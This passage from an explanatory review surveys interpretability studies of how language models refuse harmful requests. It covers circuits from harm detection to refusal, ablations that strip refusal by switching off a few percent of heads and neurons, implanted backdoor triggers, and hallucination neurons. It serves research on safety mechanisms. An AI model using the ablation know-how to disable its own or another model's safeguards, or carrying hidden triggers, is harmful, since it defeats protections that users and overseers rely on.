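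Masking doesn't test the links, but a training experiment comes closer. Miao and colleagues compared training only the neurons on the English pathway with training all the safety neurons they had found. In Gemma, the two did almost equally well, with 0.19% and 0.23% harmful answers on AdvBench-x. In Qwen3-8B, the pathway version did clearly better, with 1.8% against 5.5%. Choosing neurons by their links therefore seems to help in one model, but this is only indirect evidence that signals travel along those links.

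### From detecting harm to refusing

Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, tested a link in the path to refusal more directly. They propose three stages, which they looked for in six models with 4 to 8 billion parameters:

1. Detection heads, mostly in the early and middle layers, attend to the harmful word in a request.
2. Safety neurons in the middle and late layers strengthen the signal.
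3. Refusal heads in the late layers turn it into a refusal.

To find the detection heads, they used 51 pairs of prompts that differ by one word, such as requests to make a bomb and to make a model. They chose the heads whose attention to that word increased most when it was harmful. For the other two stages, they selected heads and neurons whose output points along a refusal direction.

Removing detection heads or safety neurons weakened the refusal heads' contribution, while removing random parts had little effect. This fits the proposed order, but two parts can also change together because both depend on something earlier. Chu and colleagues therefore swapped only the detection heads' output between the harmful and harmless versions of a prompt.

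Suppose the refusal heads contribute 10 on a harmful prompt and 2 on the matching harmless prompt, a gap of 8. If swapping in the harmless signal lowers the 10 to 7.6, the swap accounts for 30% of the gap, and if swapping in the harmful signal raises the 2 to 6.8, it accounts for 60%. Five of the models gave results roughly like these.

| Model | Harmless signal put into harmful prompt | Harmful signal put into harmless prompt |
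|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 30.3% | 65.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 34.6% | 70.6% |
| Guanaco-7B | 31.1% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.3% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.5% | 59.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.7% | 18.2% |

This is the strongest evidence for a link in any of these refusal studies, because the swap leaves everything before the detection heads unchanged. But the path is not the only one, since removing the signal eliminates at most about a third of the effect. Adding the signal produces a good deal more of the effect, a difference we would expect if other signals can partly compensate for the detection heads. The swap also doesn't show that the signal passes through the safety neurons.

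The link is barely present in Llama-3-8B, and Chu and colleagues suggest that this model's pathway is more diffuse or partly bypassed. Yet removing the top 1% of the selected parts in this model cut the share of safe answers under attack from 75% to 2%. In Llama-2-7B, where the link is much stronger, the same removal cut the share only from 54% to 40%. So the importance of the parts doesn't depend simply on the strength of the traced link between them.

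Orgad and colleagues could remove refusal by deleting weights in five to seven consecutive layers. This is compatible with a path that runs from the early layers to the late ones, because breaking the path in one place can be enough to stop the behaviour.

The size of this circuit depends largely on the cutoffs Chu and colleagues chose, which keep the top 3% of heads for each of the two roles and the top 1% of neurons. In Qwen3-4B, the neuron cutoff gives about 3,500 neurons, seventy times as many as the 50 that Liu and colleagues linked to the opening of a refusal in the same family of models.

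### SafeSeek and the size of a safety circuit

*SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) avoids a fixed cut-off by giving every attention head and neuron an on–off switch and using gradient descent to find a good setting for all the switches at once. The training rewards finding a set of components that refuses harmful requests by itself, while the rest of the model keeps its other abilities but no longer refuses. A penalty on size keeps the set small, so the final number of components in it still depends on how strong the researchers make the penalty.

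In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, switching off 3.03% of the attention heads (about 31) and 0.79% of the neurons raised the rate of harmful answers from 0.8% to 96.9% on one set of requests and from 7.9% to 81.5% on another. Accuracy on a standard test of general knowledge fell from 69.7% to 64.2%. The model's safeguard against harmful answers is therefore sparse and mostly separable from its general knowledge.

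The evidence for sufficiency is less convincing. With only 0.32% of the heads and 1.38% of the neurons left on, the model gave no harmful answers. But that leaves about three heads out of 1,024, and a model that writes nonsense would also get a perfect score. Yu and colleagues recognise this problem in one of their hidden-trigger tests, where the trigger stopped working only because the model had collapsed. The figures also show that the set whose removal stops refusal differs from the set tested alone.

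The result also depends on which kind of unit is removed. When Yu and colleagues removed only whole attention heads, they had to remove 8.89% of them, and the rate of harmful answers reached just 60%. Removing only neurons, they needed 0.32% to raise the rate to 96%. Their definition of a neuron can include units inside attention, so these percentages aren't directly comparable with those for MLP neurons.

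Yu and colleagues also studied backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trigger switches on. They trained models to refuse, answer harmful requests or mislabel news when given a trigger, then searched for the parts responsible. Removing 0.08% to 0.42% of the neurons largely disabled each backdoor. In Llama, for example, it reduced the success rate of the trigger for harmful answers from 96% to 5.5% on new data. These circuits are smaller than the one for refusal, but a behaviour that researchers add through brief training may be unusually easy to isolate.

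### How the cases compare

| Study | Parts | Layers spanned | Shape | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandey | 11 to 57 heads | 50 to 79 of 80 in Qwen2.5-72B | Linked heads, order unclear | Random heads, some matched for weight size |
| Lim and colleagues | 10 features from a list of 112 | Several | Two hubs | Other features from the same list |
| *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* | Groups of features for many harms | Several | Converging tree | Changes to selected features |
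| Miao and colleagues | 3,971 entries in Gemma, 5,038 in Qwen | All, because of the selection rule | Network between adjacent layers | Random set of equal size |
| Chu and colleagues | 3% of heads for each role, 1% of neurons | Early to late | Three-stage chain | Random parts, swaps in both directions |
| Yu and colleagues | 3.03% of heads, 0.79% of neurons in Llama | Not measured | Set of parts without traced links | Other choices of unit, no random set |

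All six studies describe a sparse structure, and none places it in a single layer. Otherwise, the shapes they report depend heavily on their methods. Miao and colleagues choose the top 3% of neurons in every layer and link only neighbouring layers, so their pathway will always look like a network running through the whole model. Chu and colleagues define three roles in advance and find parts to fill each one, while SafeSeek's switches can only produce a set of parts.

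Only the studies of sycophancy and secret-keeping trace an unwanted behaviour that the model learned in its ordinary training. The clearest result on sycophancy concerns heads that help a model resist the user, and in the secret-keeping work the model is following an instruction. None of the six studies traces a signal while the model is writing a harmful answer, the stage at which Orgad and colleagues found the widest spread across layers.

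## What a tree-like or cascade-like pattern would establish

A chain or tree of connections proves little by itself, because some common methods produce one whatever the model is doing. Several of the refusal studies show something like this. The pattern is appealing because it suggests that a behaviour starts in one place and follows a route that a developer could block.

### Chains, trees and cascades

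A directed graph is a set of nodes joined by arrows. Here the nodes are attention heads, neurons or features, and an arrow from A to B means A directly affects B.

- A chain is a single line of nodes, each affecting only the next.
- A branching tree starts from one node, and every other node has exactly one arrow coming in. An army's command structure has this shape.
- A converging tree runs the other way, with many nodes merging step by step into one, as streams merge into a river.
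- In a general directed graph, routes can split and merge again, so a node can have several arrows in and several out.

Harmless behaviours produce these shapes too. When a model completes the acronym for "National Digital Analytics Group", Ameisen and colleagues' graph has separate paths from each of the last three words that converge on "DAG". When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, some features estimate the sum while others compute its last digit, and the two paths merge later.

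A cascade is a process in which activity at one stage triggers activity at the next, often growing as it goes. It can follow a chain, a tree or a more tangled graph. In a prompt about capital cities, for example, features for Copenhagen activate a feature for Denmark, and the city and country features then reinforce each other through later layers. None of these graphs can contain a loop within a single pass through a transformer, because each layer affects only later ones. A loop requires the model's output to be fed back in as input, as in Kompella and Mahajan's account of refusal.

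Network scientists have tried to measure how tree-like a graph is. Corominas-Murtra, Goñi and colleagues (2013), in *On the origins of Hierarchy in Complex Networks*, compare the uncertainty about which route to take when following the arrows with the uncertainty when tracing them backwards:

treeness = (H_forward − H_backward) / (the larger of the two)

Each H is an average uncertainty, equal to log 4 when there are four equally likely routes. The full measure also averages this over trimmed versions of the graph. *Hierarchy measure for complex networks* (2012) instead uses the share of the other nodes that each node can reach. In a chain of four nodes, those shares are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The score adds up how far each share falls below the highest and divides the total by three, which gives (1/3 + 2/3 + 1) / 3 = 0.67. Both measures are easy to calculate for small graphs.

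| Graph | Treeness | Reach score |
|---|---|---|
| Chain: A → B → C → D | 0 | 0.67 |
| Branching: A → B, C and D | 1 | 1 |
| Converging: A, B and C → D | −1 | 0.11 |
| Split and merge: A → B and C → D | 0 | 0.78 |

The converging tree scores lowest on both measures, yet the harm features that contribute to refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku have that shape. A researcher who calls a model's mechanism "hierarchical" therefore tells readers very little without specifying the shape.

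Corominas-Murtra and colleagues also measured hierarchy in 125 real networks, from electronic circuits to food webs. Most fell within the range of random graphs, with gene networks and food webs as the main exceptions. They conclude that hierarchical order may be a by-product of chance. None of the networks was a language model, but a researcher who finds a somewhat tree-like graph in a language model should first check how often random graphs are just as tree-like.

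### Causes and concepts

"Hierarchy" is also ambiguous in a way that matters more here. It can mean a flow hierarchy, in which earlier parts affect later ones, or a nested hierarchy, in which broad things contain narrower ones. *Interplay Between Hierarchy and Centrality in Complex Networks* (2021) lists military command and food webs as flow hierarchies, and taxonomies as nested ones. The word can also mean just a ranking, such as a list of neurons sorted by importance, which needs no links between the items. *Towards a Quantitative Theory of Digraph-Based Complexes* (2024) calls this an order hierarchy.

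Some sparse autoencoders are designed to learn nested hierarchies. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) trains several sets of features, each contained in the next. The smallest set has to reconstruct the activation alone, so it tends to learn general concepts such as punctuation, and the larger sets can add specific ones such as commas. This addresses a fault in ordinary sparse autoencoders. In one, a feature for female words stopped responding to "Lily" because another feature had come to represent that name instead.

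Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, go further and assign features to parents. Earlier methods had identified parents and children mainly by

coverage = (times both are active) / (times the child is active)

If a comma feature is active 200 times and a punctuation feature is active on 198 of those occasions, coverage is 99%. Cao and colleagues show that relying on coverage can produce false parent-child pairs. A feature for words such as "today" and "morning" was given a child that responded to "Republican" and "Democrat", because the time feature was faintly active on political words. Another feature had no clear meaning but was active on 20% of all tokens, so it passed as the parent of many others. Their method also requires the parent's direction to help reconstruct the child's concept.

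Even a perfect tree of this kind would not show that one feature causes another. The autoencoder reads a single layer, so "punctuation" and "comma" are two descriptions of the same vector. In a Tree SAE, a child can be active only if its parent is, but that rule is part of the autoencoder, not the language model.

A taxonomy and a causal graph can run in opposite directions. A taxonomy of harm puts "harmful request" above "dangerous chemical mixture". In the refusal graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku, the feature for the specific danger comes first and feeds the general one. According to this graph, suppressing the general feature would weaken refusal but leave the specific features active. A researcher who mistook the taxonomy for a causal graph would expect the specific features to be suppressed too.

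### How much a sparse tree rules out

Saying that a behaviour in a transformer runs along a tree with few links is a strong claim, because the residual stream lets every part read what every earlier part wrote. Fifty parts at successive stages could have 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 direct links, and a tree that joins them uses 49, so the claim implies that the other 1,176 links hardly matter to the behaviour.

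The number of complete routes is far larger. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, worked this out for image classifiers whose blocks also add their output to a running vector. With two blocks,

y₂ = y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀))

The input can skip both blocks, pass through either one, or pass through both. Each further block doubles the number of routes, so n blocks give 2ⁿ. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with two blocks each, which gives 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion routes, before counting separate heads and token positions. Most of these possible routes may carry almost nothing. They also can't generally be measured one by one, because f₂ receives a sum and its output may not split into a separate contribution from each term.

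Veit and colleagues tested how much their networks depended on any one route. In an older design without skip connections, deleting any single layer reduced accuracy to chance. In a residual network with 54 blocks, deleting one block leaves half the routes intact, and accuracy hardly changed in most cases. The error rose smoothly as they deleted more blocks and was still around 0.2 with ten gone. It also rose gradually as they swapped the order of more blocks.

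The routes that mattered in training were also fairly short. Routes longer than about 20 blocks contributed almost nothing to the gradient, even though more than 95% of all routes pass through 19 to 35 of the 54 blocks.

These tests measured the overall accuracy of image classifiers. A language model could keep its general ability after losing one layer but still lose a particular behaviour that depended on that layer. The results still show that a network with skip connections doesn't have to work as a chain, so anyone who claims that one does needs evidence.

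### How pruning produces a tree

The simplest way to get a tree is to keep only each part's strongest input. Every part except those at the start then has one incoming arrow, which is almost exactly how *The Atlas for the Aspiring Network Scientist* (2021) defines an arborescence, the technical name for a perfect branching tree. Since a single pass has no loops, the rule always gives one tree or several separate ones, whatever the original connections were. It also hides near-ties. If C receives 51% of its input from A and 49% from B, the drawing shows A as the only parent, though a small change in the prompt could replace it with B. Keeping only each part's strongest output gives converging trees in the same way.

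A cut-off can do much the same. Suppose a part receives 10% of its input from one source and 1% from each of 90 others. With a cut-off of 5%, the drawing shows only the strongest source. If that source and the one before it receive their input in the same proportions, the drawing shows a clean chain. But over three steps, that chain carries only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the influence that reaches the final part, and the drawing leaves out the other 99.9%.

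A rule that kept enough sources to account for 80% of the input would make the same part look like a hub with 71 inputs, consisting of the strongest source and 70 of the weak ones. Ameisen and colleagues prune by cumulative influence, which avoids the worst of this problem. Their pruned graphs often still contain hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links. A tree with 300 nodes has only 299 links, so these graphs are far from being trees. To make the simpler diagrams in their case studies, they further grouped and selected nodes by hand. They left out parts they regarded as necessary but uninteresting, such as features that recognise a maths problem, and did not measure how much of the behaviour the diagrams explain.

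Percentages can also exaggerate the combined effect of the weak sources, because methods that rank by influence often leave out whether a source raises or lowers the part's activity. If the 90 weak sources have random signs, they mostly cancel, and their combined effect is typically about √90 ≈ 9.5, roughly the same as the strong source's 10. If they all have the same sign, their combined effect is 90. Distinguishing these cases requires the signed total or an experiment that removes the weak sources together.

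The choice of auxiliary model can change a graph's shape before any pruning. In the graphs of Ameisen and colleagues, the average path from input to output had 2.3 links with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates that the shorter graph can leave out real steps. The test case is a tiny network that the researchers built by hand, so they knew the right answer. The network takes four inputs of +1 or −1 and checks whether a differs from b and c differs from d. Its first layer detects the differences. Its second layer has one neuron, which computes

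output = max(0, number of differing pairs − 1)

so two differing pairs give 1 and anything less gives 0. This is a small converging tree with two steps. The cross-layer transcoder reproduced the output perfectly, but none of its second-layer features was ever active. It had learned to recognise the successful combinations of inputs and to write the final answer directly from the first layer. Cutting the connection between the real network's layers breaks the network, which shows that the redrawn graph is wrong.

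Training encourages this because it penalises the transcoder for activating features, and a feature that is already active can write to later layers with little extra penalty. There are signs of the same thing in language models, according to a longer account of the work. In the cross-layer graphs for prompts given to Gemma-2-2B, nearly all the direct contribution to the top answer came from the first two layers. In the per-layer graphs, the contribution built up steadily with depth. This evidence is indirect, since nobody knows the true graph for Gemma. The hand-built network also has only 16 possible inputs, which makes a lookup table unusually easy to learn.

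### The long tail of weak links

Sparse autoencoders are trained to keep few features active, but this training doesn't limit the number of connections between features. In practice, a feature usually responds slightly to a very large number of earlier ones, and these small effects can add up. One likely cause is that signals have to overlap in the residual stream, so a component that reads one signal also picks up traces of others. According to Elhage and colleagues, the number of neurons that have written to the residual stream by the middle of a 50-layer transformer is about 100 times the number of dimensions in the stream.

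The most detailed measurements come from Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and rewrote it as about 331 million direct links between tokens, positions, features and possible outputs. They estimated how much each link changes the model's predictions, and for a sample of links they measured whether removing them made the predictions better or worse.

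Many links were dispensable. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only 0.01, which corresponds to a drop of about 1% in the probability of the right next token. Removing 85% raised it by 0.07, a drop of about 7%, but still left about 50 million links. When the researchers kept only 1%, about as many links as the original model has parameters, performance was much worse.

| Share of links kept | What the remaining links preserve |
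|---|---|
| 30% | Loss rises by 0.01 |
| 15% | Loss rises by 0.07 |
| 13.6% | An estimated 99% of the measured benefit |
| 2.4% | An estimated 90% of the measured benefit |

The benefit is concentrated, with a long tail. About 8 million links would provide 90% of it, and going from 90% to 99% takes more than five times as many. Both estimates come from adding up the links' separate benefits, so removing many links at once could have a different effect.

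The size of a link's weight is also a poor guide to whether the link matters. The strongest direct link from the token "IN", as in the last part of ACETYLCHOLINE, favours the ending "utions". That ending never follows "IN" in the training text, so the link only makes predictions worse. Other parts of the model outweigh it, and it has little effect. A tree drawn from the largest weights would still include it.

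Turner and colleagues measured everything that one tiny model does, and a single behaviour might need far fewer connections. They also stress that a model can look dense when described with one set of features and sparse when described with another. Their study shows that few active features and few connections are separate findings, even in a model with one layer, but it doesn't show that harmful behaviour is diffuse. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits traced through MLP neurons can be as sparse as those traced through learned features. This is good evidence against the idea that sparse circuits exist only in auxiliary models, but a small set of neurons can still be densely connected.

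Some researchers have tried training models with sparse connections from the start. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained models with most weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections, and found small circuits that people could interpret. The sparser models were less capable for their size. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a post about the approach, calls the models very expensive to train. Others leave the language model unchanged and train transcoders whose features can each depend on only a few earlier ones. If such methods succeed, they will show that a network with few connections can do the task, but not that an ordinary model does it that way.

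### Tests that could tell the accounts apart

Six kinds of test would help distinguish a real chain from redundant routes or a diffuse cause. The same predictions apply to each branch of a tree.

| Test | Chain | Redundant set | Diffuse cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut one traced link | The behaviour stops | Little changes until the researcher cuts every alternative | The behaviour weakens slightly |
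| Restore only the traced path | The behaviour returns | The behaviour returns, and does so for other paths too | Little returns |
| Change an early part but hold a middle part fixed | The early change has no effect on the output | The effect arrives by another route | Most of the effect arrives |
| Shuffle the links and prune again | The real path carries far more influence than shuffled ones | Several real paths do | The real path looks like the shuffled ones |
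| Trace harmless behaviours the same way | Few of the same links appear, if the chain is specific to harm | Few of the same routes appear, if they are specific to harm | Similar small contributions appear everywhere |
| Try new prompts | The same links matter | Different members of the set may take over | The traced links keep changing |

Cutting links is most informative when a researcher cuts progressively more of them and records the behaviour's strength after each cut. Suppose a behaviour has a strength of 100 and involves ten links. In the redundant case, any one link is enough to produce the full strength, while in the diffuse case each link contributes 10.

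| Links cut | Chain | Redundant set | Diffuse cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 90 |
| 5 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 9 | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This works only if the output is a continuous score. Suppose the researcher records only whether the model gives a harmful answer, which it does whenever the strength is above 40. The diffuse behaviour will then seem unaffected by five cuts and vanish at the sixth, so it would look redundant. The deletions by Orgad and colleagues in separate halves of a Qwen model leave a similar ambiguity.

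Choosing where to intervene after seeing the results also makes a link too easy to confirm. Ameisen and colleagues typically tried an intervention at many layers and used the layer where it had the largest effect. A stricter test would choose the layer using one set of prompts and measure the effect on another.

Restoring only the traced path needs its own controls, because a search can assemble a circuit that the model doesn't use. In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori repeated the sparse-weight experiments and gave the pruning method a nonsense task, finding a circuit that follows a male name with "is" and a female name with "when". About 30 nodes did this with more than 95% accuracy, compared with about ten for the real task of choosing "he" or "she". The smaller number for the real task is reassuring, but a compact, accurate circuit evidently doesn't prove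 that the model already had a circuit for the task.

Pruning can also leave a circuit that follows a rule the full model doesn't rely on. Drori pruned the model using sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which should continue with "him". The two people always had different genders, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. Of 100 pruning runs that differed only in their random starting point and the order of the data, 77 produced circuits that performed well on such sentences. When both people had the same gender, many of those 77 circuits gave almost no probability to the right pronoun, although the full model got 81% of these cases right.

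One reader of that post suggested a better restoration test. Switching off everything outside the circuit at once can remove large effects that happen to cancel, so a circuit can pass even though it omits the components that produce them. Switching off different random subsets, or subsets chosen to do the most damage, makes this less likely.

Within one pass, later layers can't affect earlier ones, so finding that an early part affects a late one fits every account. A more useful test checks whether the effect goes through the proposed middle part. A similar test can identify a cascade. Suppose a harm signal has strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8 at four successive layers. Each layer might double what it receives, or the last three might separately read the original signal and add 1, 2 and 4. Removing the 1 that the second layer adds would lower the final strength from 8 to 4 if each layer doubles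 its input, but only to 7 if the layers work separately. The rising harm scores in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct could have come from either arrangement.

Comparing a graph with shuffled versions of itself shows whether its pattern could have arisen by chance. *People, Places & Things* (2026), a study of networks of research programmes, uses the standard method of comparing each network with 100 random versions that keep every node's number of incoming and outgoing links. If a method has already given every node one incoming link, however, the comparison cannot test the shape, because every shuffled version that respects the order of the layers will also consist of trees. The researcher should shuffle the original link strengths first, then prune the real and shuffled graphs by the same rule. If the strongest path in the real graph carries 12% of the influence, and those in the shuffled graphs average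 11% with a standard deviation of 2 points, the path is unremarkable. A path that carried 30% would be 9.5 standard deviations above the average.

Comparing harmful behaviours with harmless ones shows whether the structure has anything to do with harm. The graph for the harmless acronym task also converges, so a converging shape can't be a sign of danger. If harmful and harmless behaviours share a shape but use different links, the shape might reflect how the model combines evidence in general. Shared links would suggest mechanisms that serve many purposes.

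### What a developer could do with a confirmed tree

A tree that passed these tests would show developers where to monitor a model or intervene. In a converging tree, a monitor placed after the branches meet would cover every kind of request that enters through them, while monitors placed before that point could tell one kind from another. In a branching tree, developers could stop every branch by blocking the root, or block a single branch and leave the others working. The size of each link would also help them predict how much an intervention should change the behaviour.

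The tree would cover only the prompts and routes that the researchers had tested, so an auditor couldn't rely on it alone to certify that a model can't produce a particular kind of harm. Other routes to the same behaviour might stay inactive until something blocks the first.

The relearning in Orgad and colleagues' altered models suggests that further training could also make the tree out of date, so a developer would need to repeat the tests after each update.

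A causal tree also wouldn't reveal intent. In the multiple-choice case that Goel and colleagues describe, a signal of possible harm leads a model to pick a wrong answer. A complete map of that route would explain how the wrong answer arises. A researcher would need other evidence to argue that the model was trying to mislead the user, such as the model finding new ways to give a false impression when the original route is blocked.

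## Whether the located parts are unique, stable and unusual

A small set of neurons can predict a behaviour, and even change it, without being the only set that can. A second search on slightly different data may find other neurons, and harmless behaviours may rely on sets that are just as small. Researchers have checked these possibilities most thoroughly for hallucination, in which a model gives a fluent but false answer.

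### Hallucination neurons

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, reported that fewer than 0.1% of a model's MLP neurons can predict whether it is hallucinating. They asked six models each trivia question ten times, and for each model kept 1,000 questions it always got right and 1,000 it always got wrong. They measured how much every neuron contributed to its layer's output during the answer, then trained a linear classifier to separate false answers from true ones, using a penalty that sets most weights to exactly zero. They called the neurons with positive weights "H-neurons".

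In Llama-3.1-8B, only about nine neurons were left. They classified 70% of answers to new trivia questions correctly, compared with 56% for the same number of random neurons. On questions about things that don't exist, the remaining neurons did worse than random ones in this model but better in the other five models.

Gao and colleagues also multiplied the activity of these neurons by factors from 0 to 3. Higher activity generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading passages, abandon correct answers when challenged and comply with harmful requests. They concluded that the neurons encode a general tendency to comply, which would link hallucination to sycophancy.

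*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the work on Google's Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it. A few neurons were again enough to detect false answers. A classifier using nine neurons in Gemma scored 0.81 on trivia, and one using eight scored 0.97 on biomedical questions. The score is the chance that the classifier ranks a random false answer above a random true one, so guessing would score 0.5.

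Switching off the nine trivia neurons had a real but small causal effect, lowering Gemma's accuracy by 2.4 percentage points, from 49.6% to 47.2%. Switching off random neurons in the same layers gave 48.2%, so only about one point of the drop is specific to the chosen neurons. The significance test compared the altered model only with the unaltered one, not with the random control.

The direction of the effect is also odd, because switching off neurons that cause false answers should raise accuracy, not lower it. Accuracy may have dropped because the grading rule counts refusals as wrong and a less compliant model may refuse more often. But doubling the neurons' activity also lowered accuracy slightly, so mild disruption of the model seems a more likely cause.

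Cavus and colleagues then tested whether the selected neurons were unique and whether the selection was stable. Across three sets of questions, 19 of the 22 neurons selected in Gemma had a close substitute, meaning a neuron outside the set whose activity correlated with the selected neuron's at above 0.7 or below -0.7. The researchers also repeated the selection on five resampled versions of the data and compared the selected sets using the Jaccard index, which is the number of neurons two sets share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The averages were between 0.45 and 0.69. At 0.45, two sets of ten neurons share about six.

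No neuron was selected for all three sets of questions. But four were selected for both the trivia and the biomedical sets, far more than chance would produce, so the selection isn't random.

### Why a sparse classifier picks arbitrarily

The instability comes from how such a classifier handles neurons that carry the same information. In an invented example, neurons A and B both respond to false answers, and their activity correlates at 0.97.

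| Answer | True or false | Activity of A | Activity of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | False | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| 2 | False | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 3 | True | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 4 | True | 1.2 | 0.9 |

The classifier multiplies each neuron's activity by a weight and adds the results. Suppose training finds the smallest total weight that scores false answers 4 points higher than true ones. If the training data contain only answers 1 and 3, the gap in activity is 2.1 for neuron A and 1.8 for neuron B. Using A alone requires a weight of 4 / 2.1 = 1.9, and using B alone requires 4 / 1.8 = 2.2. Any mixture requires a total between these, so the classifier uses only A and gives B a weight of zero. With answers 2 and 4 instead, the gaps are 1.6 and 2.3, and the classifier uses only B.

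A researcher who ran only the first version would report that A detects false answers and B plays no part. Penalising the squares of the weights would instead give weight to both, because two medium weights are then penalised less than one large one. On answers 1 and 3, the weights would be about 1.1 for A and 0.9 for B.

As another check, Cavus and colleagues retrained the classifier with squared weights and ranked all 348,160 neurons in Gemma. At most a quarter of the originally selected neurons reached the top of the new ranking, and for one set of questions none did.

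### Transfer to other subjects

*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) found even less support for a shared cause. For each of five models, Vaddi and Vaddi trained classifiers on six kinds of task, including trivia, law and computer code. The classifiers scored an average of 0.78 on the kind of task they were trained on and 0.56 on the others. In one model, a classifier trained on code scored 0.21 on moral judgements, so its ranking was mostly backwards. Setting the selected neurons to zero changed the rate of wrong answers by 0.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

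This is a harsh test of a hallucination detector because the tasks include judging the sentiment of financial news and spotting insecure code, where a wrong answer is a misjudgement rather than an invented fact. Some tasks also have only two possible answers, so a classifier might partly learn which answer the model gave instead of whether it was wrong. Classifiers scored between 0.63 and 0.87 when trained on one of the three sets of factual questions that Cavus and colleagues used and tested on another.

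Both follow-ups changed the neurons and measured the accuracy of the models' answers, while Gao and colleagues measured how readily the models went along with a user or a prompt. The follow-ups therefore don't directly refute the claim about compliance, but they do count against the idea that a few specific neurons cause false answers.

### A stable selection can still be wrong

Unstable selection is a warning sign, but stability alone proves little. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of ranking the rows of a model's weight matrices. Each row produces one number inside an attention or MLP part. Ranking rows by average activity gave nearly the same order from 8 text samples as from 128 (rank correlation 0.994).

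That list was consistently bad at identifying unimportant rows. When the researchers deleted the 30% of rows it ranked least important, Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose to about 140,000. The same test with a less stable, gradient-based ranking gave a perplexity of 98.

The researchers then looked for rows that push a model towards complying with harmful requests, and deleted them to make the model refuse more. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, deleting the 1 to 2% of rows picked by either of two attribution methods raised the refusal rate for requests about hate and crime from below 50% to between 82% and 95%. Yet the two methods' top 1% of rows barely overlapped, with a Jaccard index of only 0.03 to 0.06.

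The effect depends on which rows are deleted, although at least two largely different sets have the same effect. In a repeat of the test on requests about crime, the model refused 93% of the requests after deletion of the chosen rows, but only 26% on average after deletion of random rows in the same layers.

### Whether a successful edit shows where a behaviour is

Researchers often confirm that they have located a behaviour by editing that part of the network and checking that the behaviour changes. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this reasoning in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, could reproduce.

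For each fact, they first measured how much information each part of the network carried. They added random noise to the subject of a sentence, copied back the MLP activations of five neighbouring layers from the clean run, and recorded how far the right answer recovered. They then edited the MLP weights in one layer at a time to make the model state something false, for example that a university in Madrid is in Sweden.

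Measurements of which layers carried a fact barely predicted where editing it would work best. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the measurements raised this only to 94.8%. Edits worked almost perfectly in every layer tested except the last, which left little variation to explain. But the measurements also added at most 3.2 percentage points for other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact.

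Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what several others contribute. The places where a researcher can change the outcome by editing need not be the places where activation patching shows information travelling.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found a similar problem with truthfulness. Following an earlier study, they chose the 16 of Alpaca-7B's 1,024 attention heads whose activations best separated true answers from false ones. Adding a fixed direction to those heads made the model more truthful, and doing the same to 16 random heads worked much less well, which at first seemed to be strong evidence for localisation.

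However, the simple edit may suit some heads better than others. Wang and Veitch therefore trained a separate edit for each set of heads to get the best result from each. Random sets then often did as well as the chosen set, and nearly as well as training across all the heads. They also tried 24 random heads one at a time, and five were just as effective, though none of the five had stood out as a good detector of truth.

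This is one behaviour in one model, but it weakens any claim of localisation that relies on adding something to a network, because training can write a new behaviour into whichever part is edited. Deletion is less prone to this problem, since only the choice of weights to set to zero can be adjusted, and Orgad and colleagues found that random deletions had no effect on harmful answers. But the refusal results show that deletion can succeed with more than one set of weights.

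### Several circuits for one behaviour

Identifying a circuit is more ambitious than listing parts, because it means describing how the parts compute the behaviour. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual tests identify only one circuit in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained networks small enough to check every candidate circuit.

One task was "exclusive or", which outputs 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are at least two ways to compute it.

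| Input A | Input B | Either | Both | Only A | Only B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To check whether exactly one of A and B is true, a network could work out "A or B" and "A and B", then answer 1 when the first is true and the second is not. Or it could work out "only A" and "only B", then answer 1 when one of them is true. The researchers tested two candidate algorithms in a network with two hidden layers of three neurons, and both matched perfectly, even when they changed the neurons' activity and compared the effect with each algorithm's prediction. They also found many smaller networks inside this one that gave the right output on their own, each with more than one valid interpretation.

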